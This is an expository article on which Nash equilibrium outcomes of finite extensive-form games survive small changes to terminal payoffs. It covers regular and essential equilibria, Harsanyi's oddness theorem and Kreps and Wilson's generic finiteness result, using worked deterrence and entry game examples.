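# Small changes to terminal payoffs in finite extensive-form games: which Nash equilibrium outcomes survive them

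## Game trees, equilibrium outcomes and what "generic" means

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its standard models is the extensive-form game, a tree in which each move, by a player or by chance, follows a branch, and each ending gives every player a payoff. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. But whoever builds the model has to pick the payoffs, and people rarely know them exactly. A prediction is of little use if it holds when a firm's profit is 2 and fails when the profit is 2.001.

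Game theorists have studied how small changes in payoffs affect equilibria since the 1960s. The central fact about game trees is that, for almost every choice of payoffs, the equilibria lead to only finitely many different outcomes, even though there are often infinitely many equilibria. This can happen even in a game with three endings.

### Trees, strategies and outcomes

A finite game tree starts at a single node, the root, and branches until it reaches terminal nodes, where the game ends. At every other node, either a player or chance picks a branch, and chance does so with fixed probabilities. An information set is a group of one player's nodes that the player cannot tell apart when moving, so the same actions must be available at all of them.

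A "game tree" here means the moves, their order, what each player knows when moving, and the chance probabilities. The terminal payoffs, the numbers each player receives at each ending, are not part of the tree and can vary. The chance probabilities could vary too, but *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Blume and Zame, 1989) holds them fixed, and most of the literature does the same.

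The entry game that opens *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025) has an information set with more than one node. Player 1 chooses Out, which ends the game with 2 for each player, or In. After In, both players choose left or right, and player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's choice. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (3, 1) if both go left, (1, 3) if both go right, and (0, 0) if they fail to match. Player 2's only information set contains two nodes, "player 1 went left" and "player 1 went right". The tree has five endings.

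A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action at every information set the player has, including those that the plan itself rules out. Player 1 in the entry game has four pure strategies, because "Out, then left" and "Out, then right" count separately even though the second action is never reached. A player can randomize in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, from which the player draws one plan before the game starts and follows it throughout. A behavior strategy is a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set. In the entry game, specifying a mixed strategy for player 1 takes three independent probabilities, while specifying a behavior strategy takes two.

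The difference between mixed and behavior strategies mostly does not matter here. The results on payoff changes assume perfect recall, meaning that no player ever forgets what they once knew or did. By Kuhn's 1953 theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavior strategy that reaches the nodes of the tree with the same probabilities, so behavior strategies suffice.

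A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Given a profile, the probability of reaching each ending is the product of the probabilities of all the choices on the path to it, including chance moves. The resulting probability distribution over endings is called the outcome. A player's expected payoff is the average of that player's terminal payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. Two different profiles have the same outcome if they differ only at places that play never reaches.

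The normal form replaces the game tree with a table that has one cell for every combination of pure strategies. Each cell gives each player's expected payoff. The Nash equilibria of the tree are the same as those of the table, up to replacing mixed strategies with equivalent behavior strategies.

### The deterrence game

Player 1 is a firm that may enter a market, and player 2 is the firm already there. If player 1 stays Out, the payoffs are (1, 3). If player 1 goes In, player 2 observes the entry and chooses either Fight, with payoffs (0, 0), or Accommodate, with payoffs (2, 1). The normal form has four cells. Reinhard Selten used a game of this kind in 1965 to argue that some Nash equilibria are not believable. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), a survey of the field, uses the same game except that player 1 gets 3 instead of 2 when player 2 accommodates.

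| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **In** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Write p for the probability of In and f for the probability of Fight. Player 1's expected payoff is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · 2(1 − f) = 1 + p(1 − 2f),

and player 2's is

3(1 − p) + p(1 − f).

Suppose first that p is positive. Then fighting lowers player 2's payoff, so the only best reply is f = 0. Against f = 0, player 1's payoff is 1 + p, which is largest at p = 1. So the only equilibrium with any chance of entry is (In, Accommodate), with payoffs (2, 1).

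Now suppose p = 0. Player 2 gets 3 whatever f is, since nobody ever calls on player 2 to move, and so every f is a best reply. Player 1 has to be willing to stay out, which requires 1 − 2f ≤ 0, that is, f ≥ 1/2. Hence Out together with any probability of Fight between 1/2 and 1 is an equilibrium. (With van Damme's 3 in place of the 2, the threat has to be somewhat stronger: f ≥ 2/3.)

So the game has infinitely many equilibria but only two equilibrium outcomes. In the square of all pairs (p, f), the equilibria form an isolated point, (1, 0), and a line segment from (0, 1/2) to (0, 1). These are the two components of the game, where a component is a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria. Every equilibrium on the segment puts probability 1 on the ending after Out, because they differ only in what player 2 would do after an entry that does not occur.

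Selten objected to the segment of equilibria with Out because they rest on a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and that players can treat as a game of its own, because no information set crosses its boundary. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the deterrence game, player 2's decision after In is a one-player subgame in which Accommodate gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and Fight gives 0, so only (In, Accommodate) is subgame perfect.

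The set of Nash equilibria of any finite game has finitely many components, a result that van Damme credits to Kohlberg and Mertens (1986). This holds because finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the set. Expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities, and it is enough to compare each strategy with the finitely many pure ones. If the game also has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, then each component has a single outcome, as in this example. The outcome changes continuously as one moves through a component, so it cannot jump from one member of a finite list to another. *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games* (Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels, 2002) uses this fact to conclude that for almost all payoffs the outcome is constant on every component.

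### The space of payoffs

For a fixed tree with N players and Z endings, a choice of terminal payoffs is a list of N × Z real numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space of N × Z dimensions. This space has six dimensions for the deterrence game and ten for the entry game. A small change to the terminal payoffs moves this point to a nearby one. Each number may shift a little, independently of the others, while the tree stays the same.

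Some points in this space are bad because they give the game infinitely many equilibrium outcomes. In the simplest case, one player chooses between an ending with payoff a and an ending with payoff b, so the payoff space is a plane. If a > b, the player takes the first ending, and if b > a, the second, so in both cases there is one equilibrium outcome. If a = b, the player is indifferent, so every way of randomizing is an equilibrium, and there is a continuum of outcomes, one for each probability between 0 and 1. The bad points therefore form the diagonal line a = b, and any move off this line, however small, leaves only one equilibrium outcome.

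An indifferent player can do the same damage inside a larger game. In the deterrence game, raise player 2's payoff from Fight to 1, so that it ties with Accommodate. Player 2 now has no reason to avoid fighting, and the calculation above changes:

- In is optimal for player 1 whenever f ≤ 1/2, so (1, f) is an equilibrium for every f from 0 to 1/2.
- At f = 1/2 player 1 is indifferent as well, so every p works.
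- Out is optimal whenever f ≥ 1/2, as before.

The isolated point and the segment have joined into one component, a path with two corners, and the outcome varies along it. For instance, "In, followed by Fight with probability 0.3" is now an equilibrium outcome. Breaking the tie in favor of Accommodate restores the two original outcomes, while breaking it in favor of Fight leaves only Out, since player 1 would then expect a fight for certain. The tie is a single equation among six payoffs, so the payoffs that satisfy it form a five-dimensional subset of the six-dimensional payoff space.

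Bad points do not always come from two endings with equal payoffs. In the entry game, the part after In has an equilibrium in which both players randomize: player 1 goes left with probability 3/4 and player 2 with probability 1/4. It is worth 3/4 to player 1. If Out also gave player 1 exactly 3/4, then player 1 could enter with any probability at all, and the game would have a continuum of outcomes even though no two of player 1's relevant payoffs coincide. To see which payoffs cause this, let player 1 get a > 0 when both go left, d > 0 when both go right, 0 when they fail to match, and w from Out. The randomized equilibrium is worth ad/(a + d) to player 1, so the trouble arises when

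w(a + d) = ad.

This is a polynomial equation of degree two and describes a curved surface, so the definition of "generic" refers to polynomials and not only to ties.

A semi-algebraic set is defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and" and "or". *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) calls payoffs generic if they lie outside a semi-algebraic set of lower dimension than the payoff space. The diagonal in the plane, the five-dimensional slice and the curved surface are all such sets.

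Probability zero is too weak a condition for studying small changes, because a set of probability zero can still have members arbitrarily close to every point. The rational numbers, for example, have probability zero on the line, yet every interval contains some. A lower-dimensional semi-algebraic set also has probability zero, in the sense that payoffs drawn at random from any distribution with a density miss it almost surely. But Blume and Zame recall that adding the limit points of a semi-algebraic set does not raise its dimension, so one can enlarge the exceptional set to include its boundary and it remains small. Payoffs outside the enlarged set then have a whole neighborhood of other payoffs outside it, so a generic game stays generic under a small enough change.

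Each theorem has its own exceptional set, so "generic" has no definite meaning unless the property is named. In practice this is harmless, because a proof can combine finitely many exceptional sets and still have one of lower dimension, as Govindan and Wilson point out about their own argument. Some works also define the word by the property needed. Demichelis and colleagues, for example, call a game generic when its outcome is constant on every component. A result about generic payoffs does not establish that the property holds in a particular game. A modeller who uses round numbers, or who has good reasons to give two endings the same payoff, may have chosen payoffs in the exceptional set.

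### Four questions about small changes

Kreps and Wilson (1982) first showed, in *Sequential Equilibria*, that for any tree and almost all terminal payoffs, the number of equilibrium outcomes is finite. This number need not be odd. The deterrence game has two equilibrium outcomes, and van Damme notes that a tree like it keeps both at all nearby payoffs, whereas almost every payoff table has an odd number of equilibria if all its entries can be chosen freely.

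An equilibrium is locally unique if no other equilibria of the same game lie arbitrarily close to it. A game can have finitely many equilibrium outcomes and still have equilibria that are not locally unique. Here (In, Accommodate) is locally unique, but none of the equilibria with Out is. For example, there is one in which player 2 plays Fight with probability 0.7 and another in which the probability is 0.7001. No small change to the six terminal payoffs makes these equilibria locally unique, because player 2 does not move after Out, so the probability of Fight does not affect player 2's payoff.

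Then there is the question of which outcomes survive. An outcome survives if every game with close enough payoffs has an equilibrium outcome near it. Both outcomes of the deterrence game do. What the calculation used was that player 1 ranks unopposed entry above Out and Out above a fight, and that player 2 prefers accommodating to fighting. The gaps are all at least 1, so these rankings hold as long as each payoff moves by less than 1/2. Individual equilibria are more fragile. If player 1's payoff from unopposed entry rises from 2 to 2.2, staying out requires f ≥ 6/11, or about 0.545, and the old equilibrium with f = 1/2 is gone. The outcome Out is still there, held up by slightly stronger threats. (Larger changes, for instance in the payoff to Out, can of course remove it.)

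Survival in this sense is a weak test. Out passes it without being subgame perfect, so showing that an outcome survives does not show that it is plausible. The test does rule out some outcomes, though. In the one-player game with a = b, no outcome survives, because raising a slightly leaves only the first ending, raising b slightly leaves only the second, and no probability of the first ending is close to both 1 and 0.

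All of this depends on which payoffs may change. The table of the deterrence game has eight entries, but the tree has only six terminal payoffs, because both cells in the Out row come from the same ending. Every table that comes from this tree therefore lies in a six-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional space, and a theorem that holds for almost all tables could fail on that entire slice. Van Damme warns that the normal form of a nontrivial tree is never in general position, so theorems about generic tables may be of limited use for games that start out as trees. Altering the table freely also allows changes that no choice of terminal payoffs can reproduce, such as slightly raising player 2's payoff for planning to accommodate entry when no entry occurs. Some of those changes destroy outcomes that survive every small change to the terminal payoffs.

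## 1962 to 1973: finitely many equilibria when every payoff in the table can change

The early results on small payoff changes concern payoff tables rather than game trees. In a table with N players and K cells, all N × K payoffs can change independently, which makes the mathematics easier.

W. T. Wu and J. H. Jiang introduced essential equilibria in a 1962 paper, which *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) continues. An equilibrium is essential if every payoff table close enough to the original table has an equilibrium close to the original equilibrium. Essentiality resembles the survival of an outcome, except that it concerns a single equilibrium and lets every payoff in the table change.

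Not every equilibrium is essential. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Then (B, B) is an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent chooses B gets exactly 0 from either choice. If a player who chooses A against B gets 0.001 instead of 0, A becomes strictly better than B whatever the other player does, and (A, A) is the only equilibrium left.

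### A table with three equilibria

Take the part of the entry game that follows In, and treat it as a game of its own:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let x be the probability that player 1 goes left and y the probability that player 2 does. Going left instead of right gains player 1

3y − (1 − y) = 4y − 1,

and it gains player 2

x − 3(1 − x) = 4x − 3.

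The equilibria are both players choosing left, both choosing right, and the mixed equilibrium x = 3/4, y = 1/4, where both gains are zero. In the two pure equilibria, a player who switches alone loses at least 1, so both remain equilibria as long as every entry changes by less than 1/2.

The mixed equilibrium also persists, but it moves. Let player 1's payoffs be a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Player 1 is indifferent when ay + b(1 − y) = cy + d(1 − y), or

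y = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

In *Determinacy of equilibrium in outcome game forms*, Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2015) solve the same kind of equation for a general two-by-two table. If a rises from 3 to 3.1, y falls from 0.25 to about 0.244, while x stays at 3/4 because it depends only on player 2's payoffs. The formula for y gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 whenever a > c and d > b, and the same reasoning applies to x. So every table whose entries are each within 1/2 of this table's has exactly three equilibria.

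### Regular equilibria

To do this for any table, we pick for each player one strategy that the player uses with positive probability and call it the reference strategy. Each other strategy the player uses must give the same payoff as the reference, which gives one equation per strategy. The unknowns are the probabilities of these other strategies, since the reference gets the remaining probability, so there are as many equations as unknowns. The Jacobian is the square matrix of derivatives of the equations with respect to the unknowns. In the example the equations are 4y − 1 = 0 and 4x − 3 = 0, and the Jacobian has rows (0, 4) and (4, 0) and determinant −16.

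An equilibrium is regular if this matrix has a nonzero determinant and every unused strategy gives its player strictly less than the strategies that player uses. A pure equilibrium has no indifference equations, so only the second condition applies.

Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, used "regular" for the condition on the Jacobian and "quasi-strong" for the condition on unused strategies. But one determinant can test both. For every strategy k other than the reference, used or not, write the equation

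(probability of k) × (payoff of k − payoff of the reference) = 0.

If k is unused, its probability is zero, so the equation holds automatically. The derivative of that equation with respect to the probability of k is the payoff gap, and its other derivatives are zero. If k ties with the reference strategy, the gap is also zero, so the larger Jacobian has a row of zeros and is singular. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) gives a definition of this type and requires the reference strategy to be in use. Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, proved that regular equilibria are quasi-strong and essential.

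They are essential because of the implicit function theorem. If a system of equations has a nonsingular Jacobian at a solution, any small change in its coefficients leaves exactly one solution nearby, which varies smoothly with the coefficients. Here the coefficients are the payoffs. The nearby solution still gives positive probability to every strategy that was in use, and the unused strategies are still strictly worse, so the solution is an equilibrium of the new table. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) uses this argument for equilibria in which every strategy has positive probability, so there are no unused strategies to check.

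A regular equilibrium is also locally unique. Any equilibrium close enough to it must give positive probability to the same strategies, because small changes cannot reduce a positive probability to zero or make a strictly worse strategy worth playing. It must therefore solve the same equations, which have only one solution nearby. Kojima, Okada and Shindoh (1985), in *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games*, call an equilibrium strongly stable if it changes continuously and uniquely under every small payoff change. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, extend the argument to games that move between finitely many states over time.

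The condition on unused strategies matters even when a game has only one equilibrium. Viossat (2009), in *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?*, gives a game with three players and two strategies each, whose only equilibrium is for everyone to play their first strategy. Given the others' strategies, players 1 and 3 each get 1 from either of their own, so the equilibrium is not regular. Now suppose player 3's payoff from deviating from this equilibrium is reduced slightly, to 1 − ε. If player 1 plays the second strategy with probability q, player 3 gets 1 − q from staying and (1 − q)(1 − ε) + q from deviating. Staying is optimal for every q up to ε/(1 + ε), and the other players cannot gain by deviating either, so the game has a continuum of equilibria. With ε = 0.01, q can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.0099.

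The original equilibrium is still essential, because it is the original table's only equilibrium and equilibria of nearby tables can converge only to equilibria of the original table. So an equilibrium can be essential and locally unique without being regular. In two-player games, a unique equilibrium remains unique under small changes to the payoffs, a result Viossat credits to Jansen (1981).

### Almost every table has an odd number of equilibria

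Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller, who were both studying how to compute equilibria, independently proved in 1971 that almost every payoff table has a finite and odd number of them. Rosenmüller's *On a Generalization of the Lemke–Howson Algorithm to Noncooperative N-Person Games* (1971) generalized a method that Lemke and Howson had published for two players in 1964. Harsanyi gave a new proof in 1973, in which "almost every" means all tables outside a closed set of measure zero.

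Harsanyi first uses Sard's theorem to show that almost every table has only regular equilibria. The theorem applies to smooth maps between two spaces of the same dimension. The Jacobian of such a map may be singular at many points, but the values the map takes at those points form a set of measure zero.

To use the theorem, Harsanyi fixes which strategies are in use and solves the indifference equations for payoffs instead of probabilities. In a two-by-two table where both players mix, player 1's equation becomes

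c = a + (b − d)(1 − y)/y.

One can therefore choose x, y and six of the eight payoffs freely, then solve the two indifference equations for the other two payoffs. This maps eight numbers to the eight payoffs in a table, and the tables it produces are exactly those with an equilibrium of this kind. The derivative of c with respect to y is (d − b)/y². It is zero only if b = d, and then a = c as well, so player 1 gets the same payoff from both strategies whatever player 2 does. Player 2's equation works the same way. The bad tables therefore satisfy at least two equalities among their eight payoffs, so they form a set of dimension at most six. In larger tables the bad cases are harder to describe, but Sard's theorem covers them without requiring a description.

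There are only finitely many choices of which strategies are in use, so the bad tables from all the cases together still have measure zero. A tie with an unused strategy adds an equation without adding an unknown, so such ties also occur only on a set of measure zero. Harsanyi also proves that these exceptional sets are closed, so every table close enough to a good one is good. Jansen proves in *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (1981) that, for two players, the tables with only regular equilibria form an open and dense set.

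If every equilibrium of a table is regular, the table has only finitely many. Infinitely many equilibria would have to accumulate at some point, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. That point would itself be an equilibrium with others arbitrarily close to it, which is impossible because a regular equilibrium has no others near it.

The proof that the number is odd follows curves of equilibria. Harsanyi changes each player's payoff to

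(1 − t) × (original payoff) + t × (sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities).

At t = 1 only the logarithms count, and in the only equilibrium every player gives all their strategies equal probability. As t falls to 0, the equilibria trace out curves. For positive t no equilibrium gives any strategy probability zero, because the logarithm would make the payoff minus infinity, so the curves can end only at t = 1 or t = 0. Exactly one curve starts at t = 1, and it leads to one equilibrium of the original game. The other equilibria of the original game come in pairs, because a curve joins each of them to one other.

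In the two-by-two game above, the curve from x = y = 1/2 leads to the mixed equilibrium, and another curve joins the two pure equilibria. The curves cross at t ≈ 0.29 because of the symmetry between the players. Harsanyi handles crossings by continuing each curve smoothly through them. The odd number of equilibria also follows from the index, which assigns each regular equilibrium a sign of +1 or −1. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) uses the result that these signs add up to +1. In this game, each pure equilibrium has sign +1 and the mixed one has sign −1.

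The finite number of equilibria can still be fairly large. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, gives a game with three players and two strategies each that has nine equilibria, the maximum number of isolated equilibria for a game of that size. The game still has nine after slight payoff changes. Viossat notes that, for almost every payoff table, small enough changes leave the number of equilibria the same. Bich and Fixary (2024), in *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria*, extend the result that almost every table has an odd number of equilibria to large classes of games with polynomial payoff functions.

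### Why this does not settle game trees

All of these proofs let every entry of the table vary independently. In the deterrence game, the two cells in the Out row must contain the same payoffs, so only six of the eight entries can vary independently. The difference is larger in the entry game, whose table has 16 payoffs in eight cells, while its tree has ten terminal payoffs.

To see what the missing freedom does, raise player 2's payoff in the cell (Out, Fight) of the deterrence game from 3 to 3 + δ and leave the other seven numbers alone:

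| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 3 + δ | 1, 3 |
| **In** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Let p again be the probability of In and f the probability of Fight. Choosing Fight instead of Accommodate now gains player 2

δ(1 − p) − p.

If δ is negative, this is negative for every p. Player 2 accommodates, player 1 enters, and there is one equilibrium. If δ is positive, there are three:

- (In, Accommodate), as before.
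- (Out, Fight), where player 2 now strictly prefers to plan a fight.
- A mixed equilibrium with p = δ/(1 + δ) and f = 1/2. For δ = 0.01, player 1 enters with probability of about 0.0099.

So the table has an odd number of equilibria whether δ is slightly positive or slightly negative. At δ = 0 it has the isolated equilibrium and the segment of equilibria with Out. A small positive δ replaces the segment with two equilibria near its ends, and a small negative δ removes it. A change in the terminal payoffs can do neither, because it changes player 2's payoff in both Out cells by the same amount.

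The equilibria on the segment also fail a general test for regularity. Each additional strategy a player uses adds an indifference equation, and the opponents' probabilities must provide enough unknowns to solve it. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) states that in a regular equilibrium, the number of strategies a player uses, minus one, is at most the sum of the same quantity over the other players. A regular equilibrium therefore never has exactly one player randomizing, but on the segment, player 2 is the only one who randomizes whenever f is strictly between 1/2 and 1.

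The tree has a segment of this kind whenever Out gives player 1 more than the worse of the two outcomes of entry. The tables of these games form a six-dimensional region inside the exceptional set. This is consistent with the 1971 theorem, because a six-dimensional region has measure zero in the eight-dimensional space of tables.

Kreps and Wilson's 1982 theorem shows that almost all terminal payoffs give finitely many equilibrium outcomes, even when they give infinitely many equilibria. But the number of outcomes need not be odd, since the deterrence game keeps its two outcomes at all nearby terminal payoffs.

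## 1982: Kreps and Wilson prove that a game tree has finitely many equilibrium outcomes

*Sequential Equilibria* mainly proposes a new test for the credibility of equilibria, but it also contains the finiteness theorem for game trees. Kreps and Wilson fix a finite tree with perfect recall, including its chance probabilities, and prove that for all terminal payoffs outside a set of measure zero, the game has only finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes. Govindan and Wilson later gave a five-page proof in *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes* (2001).

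The exceptional set depends on the tree, and the number of outcomes depends on the payoffs. The deterrence game has two outcomes when Out gives player 1 a payoff of 1. If Out gives 3, player 1 never enters, so Out is the only outcome. If Out gives −1, player 1 always enters.

### Counting equations on the path

The proof follows the same plan as Harsanyi's proof for tables. It divides the possible outcomes into finitely many cases, according to which information sets play reaches and which actions the players use there. In each case it compares the number of unknown probabilities with the number of indifference equations.

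As in a game given by a payoff table, each action played with positive probability, other than a reference action, adds one unknown and one equation, so the number of unknowns equals the number of equations at every reached information set.

None of these equations involves behavior off the path. From a reached information set, a used action leads only to nodes that play reaches with positive probability, so its expected payoff depends only on behavior on the path. One can therefore delete every branch that play never enters and solve the equations in the pruned tree. Behavior in the deleted branches affects only whether a player would gain by switching to an unused action, so it can rule out solutions but cannot add any.

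For a table, Harsanyi could solve each indifference equation for a payoff that he was free to choose. A tree has fewer free payoffs, but it has enough for the actions on the path. Take a used action a at an information set of player n, and add the same bonus to player n's payoff at every ending that can follow a. This has the following effects:

- Action a gains exactly the bonus relative to the other actions at its information set.
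- At player n's later information sets after a, every action gains the same bonus, so no comparison changes. This step needs perfect recall: player n remembers choosing a, so every node in such an information set comes after a.
- At player n's earlier information sets, the comparison may change.
- The other players' equations stay the same, because their payoffs have not changed.

So we can solve for the bonuses at each player's last information sets first, then work back toward the root. For any starting payoffs and any probabilities of the used actions, exactly one set of bonuses for the non-reference actions satisfies all the equations.

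If there are m unknown probabilities, the equations determine m of the N × Z payoff dimensions and leave the other N × Z − m free. The m probabilities are also free, so the solution set has dimension N × Z, the same as the payoff space. Sard's theorem, applied to the map that takes each solution to its payoffs, then shows that the Jacobian is nonsingular at every solution outside a set of payoffs of measure zero. For payoffs outside that set, each solution is therefore isolated. Polynomials describe the solutions, so the solutions form finitely many connected pieces, and each piece is a single point because the solutions are isolated. There are finitely many cases, so the game has finitely many outcomes for these payoffs.

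A singular Jacobian is behind the continuum of outcomes that the entry game has when Out gives player 1 exactly 3/4. Let w be player 1's payoff from Out, and consider the case in which the players use every action. The unknowns are the probability p of In, the probability x that player 1 goes left and the probability y that player 2 does. The equations are

3y = 1 − y, x = 3(1 − x), w = 3y.

Since p appears in none of these equations, the Jacobian has a column of zeros at every solution. By Sard's theorem, the set of payoffs that allow such a solution has measure zero. Indeed, the first and third equations together require w = 3/4.

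If player 1 uses In but not Out, the third equation and the unknown p drop out. The remaining equations have the single solution x = 3/4, y = 1/4. But in the actual game w is 2, so player 1 prefers Out, and this solution is not an equilibrium. The only outcomes that pass all the tests are Out and "In, then both left".

Govindan and Wilson (2025) note that at generic payoffs, the behavior on the path is a regular equilibrium of the pruned tree. So regularity holds in the part of the tree that the players reach, even though it fails in the full table of the game tree.

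### One outcome on each component

The outcome varies continuously with the strategies, so it is constant on any connected set where it takes only finitely many values. The theorem therefore implies that, at generic payoffs, all equilibria in a component have the same outcome and give each player the same expected payoff.

The converse is also true, because every finite game has finitely many components. So the games that Demichelis and colleagues call generic are exactly those with finitely many outcomes.

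The choice between mixed and behavior strategies does not matter here, because the components of one kind correspond one to one with those of the other. Govindan and Wilson prove this correspondence, which they describe as folklore that they had not seen in print.

Two components can have the same outcome, but at generic payoffs this requires at least three players. With two players, only player 2 and chance can respond when player 1 deviates, so player 1's payoff from each deviation is linear in the probabilities of player 2's plans. The strategies of player 2 that keep player 1 on the path therefore form a convex, and hence connected, set. The same holds with the players reversed. Govindan and Wilson doubt that this property extends to more players, but say they know of no counterexample.

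A small tree provides one. Player 1 chooses Out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1, or In. After In, players 2 and 3 choose left or right without seeing each other's choice. Player 1 gets 0 if they match and 4 if they do not. If they go left with probabilities y and z, entering gives player 1

4(y + z − 2yz),

so staying out is optimal when y + z − 2yz ≤ 1/4. This holds if players 2 and 3 are both nearly certain to go left, or both nearly certain to go right. But on the line y + z = 1, the expression y + z − 2yz is at least 1/2. The line separates the two regions, so the equilibria with Out form two disconnected sets. At generic payoffs no equilibria with other outcomes can connect them, because the outcome is constant on each component. The two sets also remain separate after any small change in payoffs.

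### Which equilibria are locally unique

For generic payoffs, an equilibrium in behavior strategies is locally unique exactly when play reaches every information set with at least two actions.

Suppose first that play reaches all of them. The outcome then determines the whole equilibrium, because the probability of an action at a reached information set is

(probability of the endings reached through that action) ÷ (probability of the endings reached through that information set).

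There are only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, and the outcome varies continuously with the strategies, so any equilibrium close enough to this one has the same outcome. It therefore has the same behavior everywhere and is the same equilibrium.

Now suppose that play never reaches an information set where a player has more than one action. Changing behavior there doesn't change the outcome, and the profile remains an equilibrium as long as no player gains by deviating from the path. Govindan and Wilson describe the component as a product of three parts. Behavior is fixed at the information sets that play reaches. A player's behavior is completely free at information sets that follow that player's own deviation. At the remaining information sets, which the other players' choices keep play from reaching, behavior must deter deviations.

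The equilibria with Out in the entry game have all three parts. Player 1 is certain to choose Out. Player 1's plan for what to do after In can be anything, since player 2 cannot reach that point alone, and player 1 would judge a deviation by the best available continuation rather than the planned one. Player 2 must go left with a probability y that satisfies

3y ≤ 2 and 1 − y ≤ 2,

so y can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The component is a rectangle, with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 2/3.

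At generic payoffs, the set of deterring behavior has full dimension, and every point in it is a limit of points at which every deviation is strictly worse. At those strict points, players can change their off-path behavior slightly without making any deviation attractive, so the component contains more than one equilibrium. A connected set with more than one point has no isolated points, so no equilibrium in the component is locally unique, including those at which some deviation exactly ties, such as y = 2/3.

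To see why the payoffs must be generic, fix an outcome and let M be the largest gain any player can get by leaving the path, measured from the information set where the player leaves. M depends on off-path behavior, and the outcome is an equilibrium outcome wherever M ≤ 0. A problem arises if some off-path behavior with M = 0 is not a limit of behavior with M < 0, because M then has a local minimum there with value 0. M is built from polynomials, so it has only finitely many local minimum values. Adding a small amount t to every deviating player's payoffs after the deviation raises M by t without changing behavior on the path, so only finitely many values of t can cause the problem.

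In the deterrence game, let Out give player 1 a payoff of w. If player 2 fights with probability f, entering instead of staying out gains player 1

M = 2(1 − f) − w.

The minimum is −w, at f = 1, so the exceptional case is w = 0. Then only fighting with certainty deters entry, and Out together with Fight is a locally unique equilibrium even though player 2 never moves. At w = 0.01, any f from 0.995 to 1 deters entry, so the single equilibrium becomes a short segment of equilibria. At w = −0.01, no f deters entry, and Out is no longer an equilibrium outcome. The game has only two equilibrium outcomes at w = 0, so a game can be exceptional for local uniqueness of equilibria but not for finiteness of equilibrium outcomes.

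At the original w = 1, the rule accounts for both components. The equilibrium (In, Accommodate) is isolated because it reaches both players' information sets, while the equilibria with Out form a segment because they never reach player 2's. More generally, a pure equilibrium in a tree without chance moves follows a single path, and at generic payoffs it is locally unique only if that path passes through every information set where a player has more than one action.

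### Mixed strategies add further equilibria

An equilibrium can be locally unique in behavior strategies and still belong to a continuum in mixed strategies. Suppose both players see the result of a fair coin flip and then play matching pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium in behavior strategies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2 after either result of the flip. This equilibrium reaches every information set, and slightly different payoffs also give exactly one equilibrium in behavior strategies, close to this one.

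In mixed strategies each player has four plans, one for each pair of choices. A player can give these plans the probabilities

| Plan after first result, after second result | Probability |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | t |
| heads, tails | 1/2 − t |
| tails, heads | 1/2 − t |
| tails, tails | t |

for any t from 0 to 1/2. Heads always has probability 1/2 after each result, so the opponent has no reason to care about t. Each player can choose t separately, which gives a square of equilibria in mixed strategies with a single outcome.

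Plans can also be duplicates. In the entry game, "Out, then left" and "Out, then right" lead to the same ending whatever player 2 does. Demichelis and colleagues treat such plans as one strategy in the reduced normal form. Merging duplicates does not remove the square in the coin example, because no two of the four plans there always lead to the same outcome.

Govindan and Wilson avoid both kinds of repetition with enabling strategies. An enabling strategy assigns a number to each action that can be a player's last on some path. The number is the total probability of the plans that choose that action and all the player's earlier actions leading to it. In the coin example, all four numbers are 1/2 for each player, whatever t is. If player 1 stays out in the entry game, the numbers for Out, "In, then left" and "In, then right" are 1, 0 and 0, so x disappears and the rectangle of equilibria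 becomes a line segment.

### Sequential and perfect equilibria

The finiteness theorem covers all Nash equilibria, including those that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Kreps and Wilson introduced sequential equilibria, which are a smaller set. A sequential equilibrium includes beliefs, which assign probabilities to the nodes in each information set. Given these beliefs, the strategy of the player who moves at each information set must be optimal for the rest of the game, even if play never reaches that set. The beliefs must also be the limit of beliefs derived by Bayes' rule from strategies that give every action positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

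In the entry game, this leaves only two of the equilibria in the rectangle with outcome Out. After In, the players must be in equilibrium with each other, so either both go right, or they randomize with x = 3/4 and y = 1/4. (The third possibility, both going left, would make player 1 enter.) Both remaining equilibria produce Out, so that outcome is still an equilibrium outcome.

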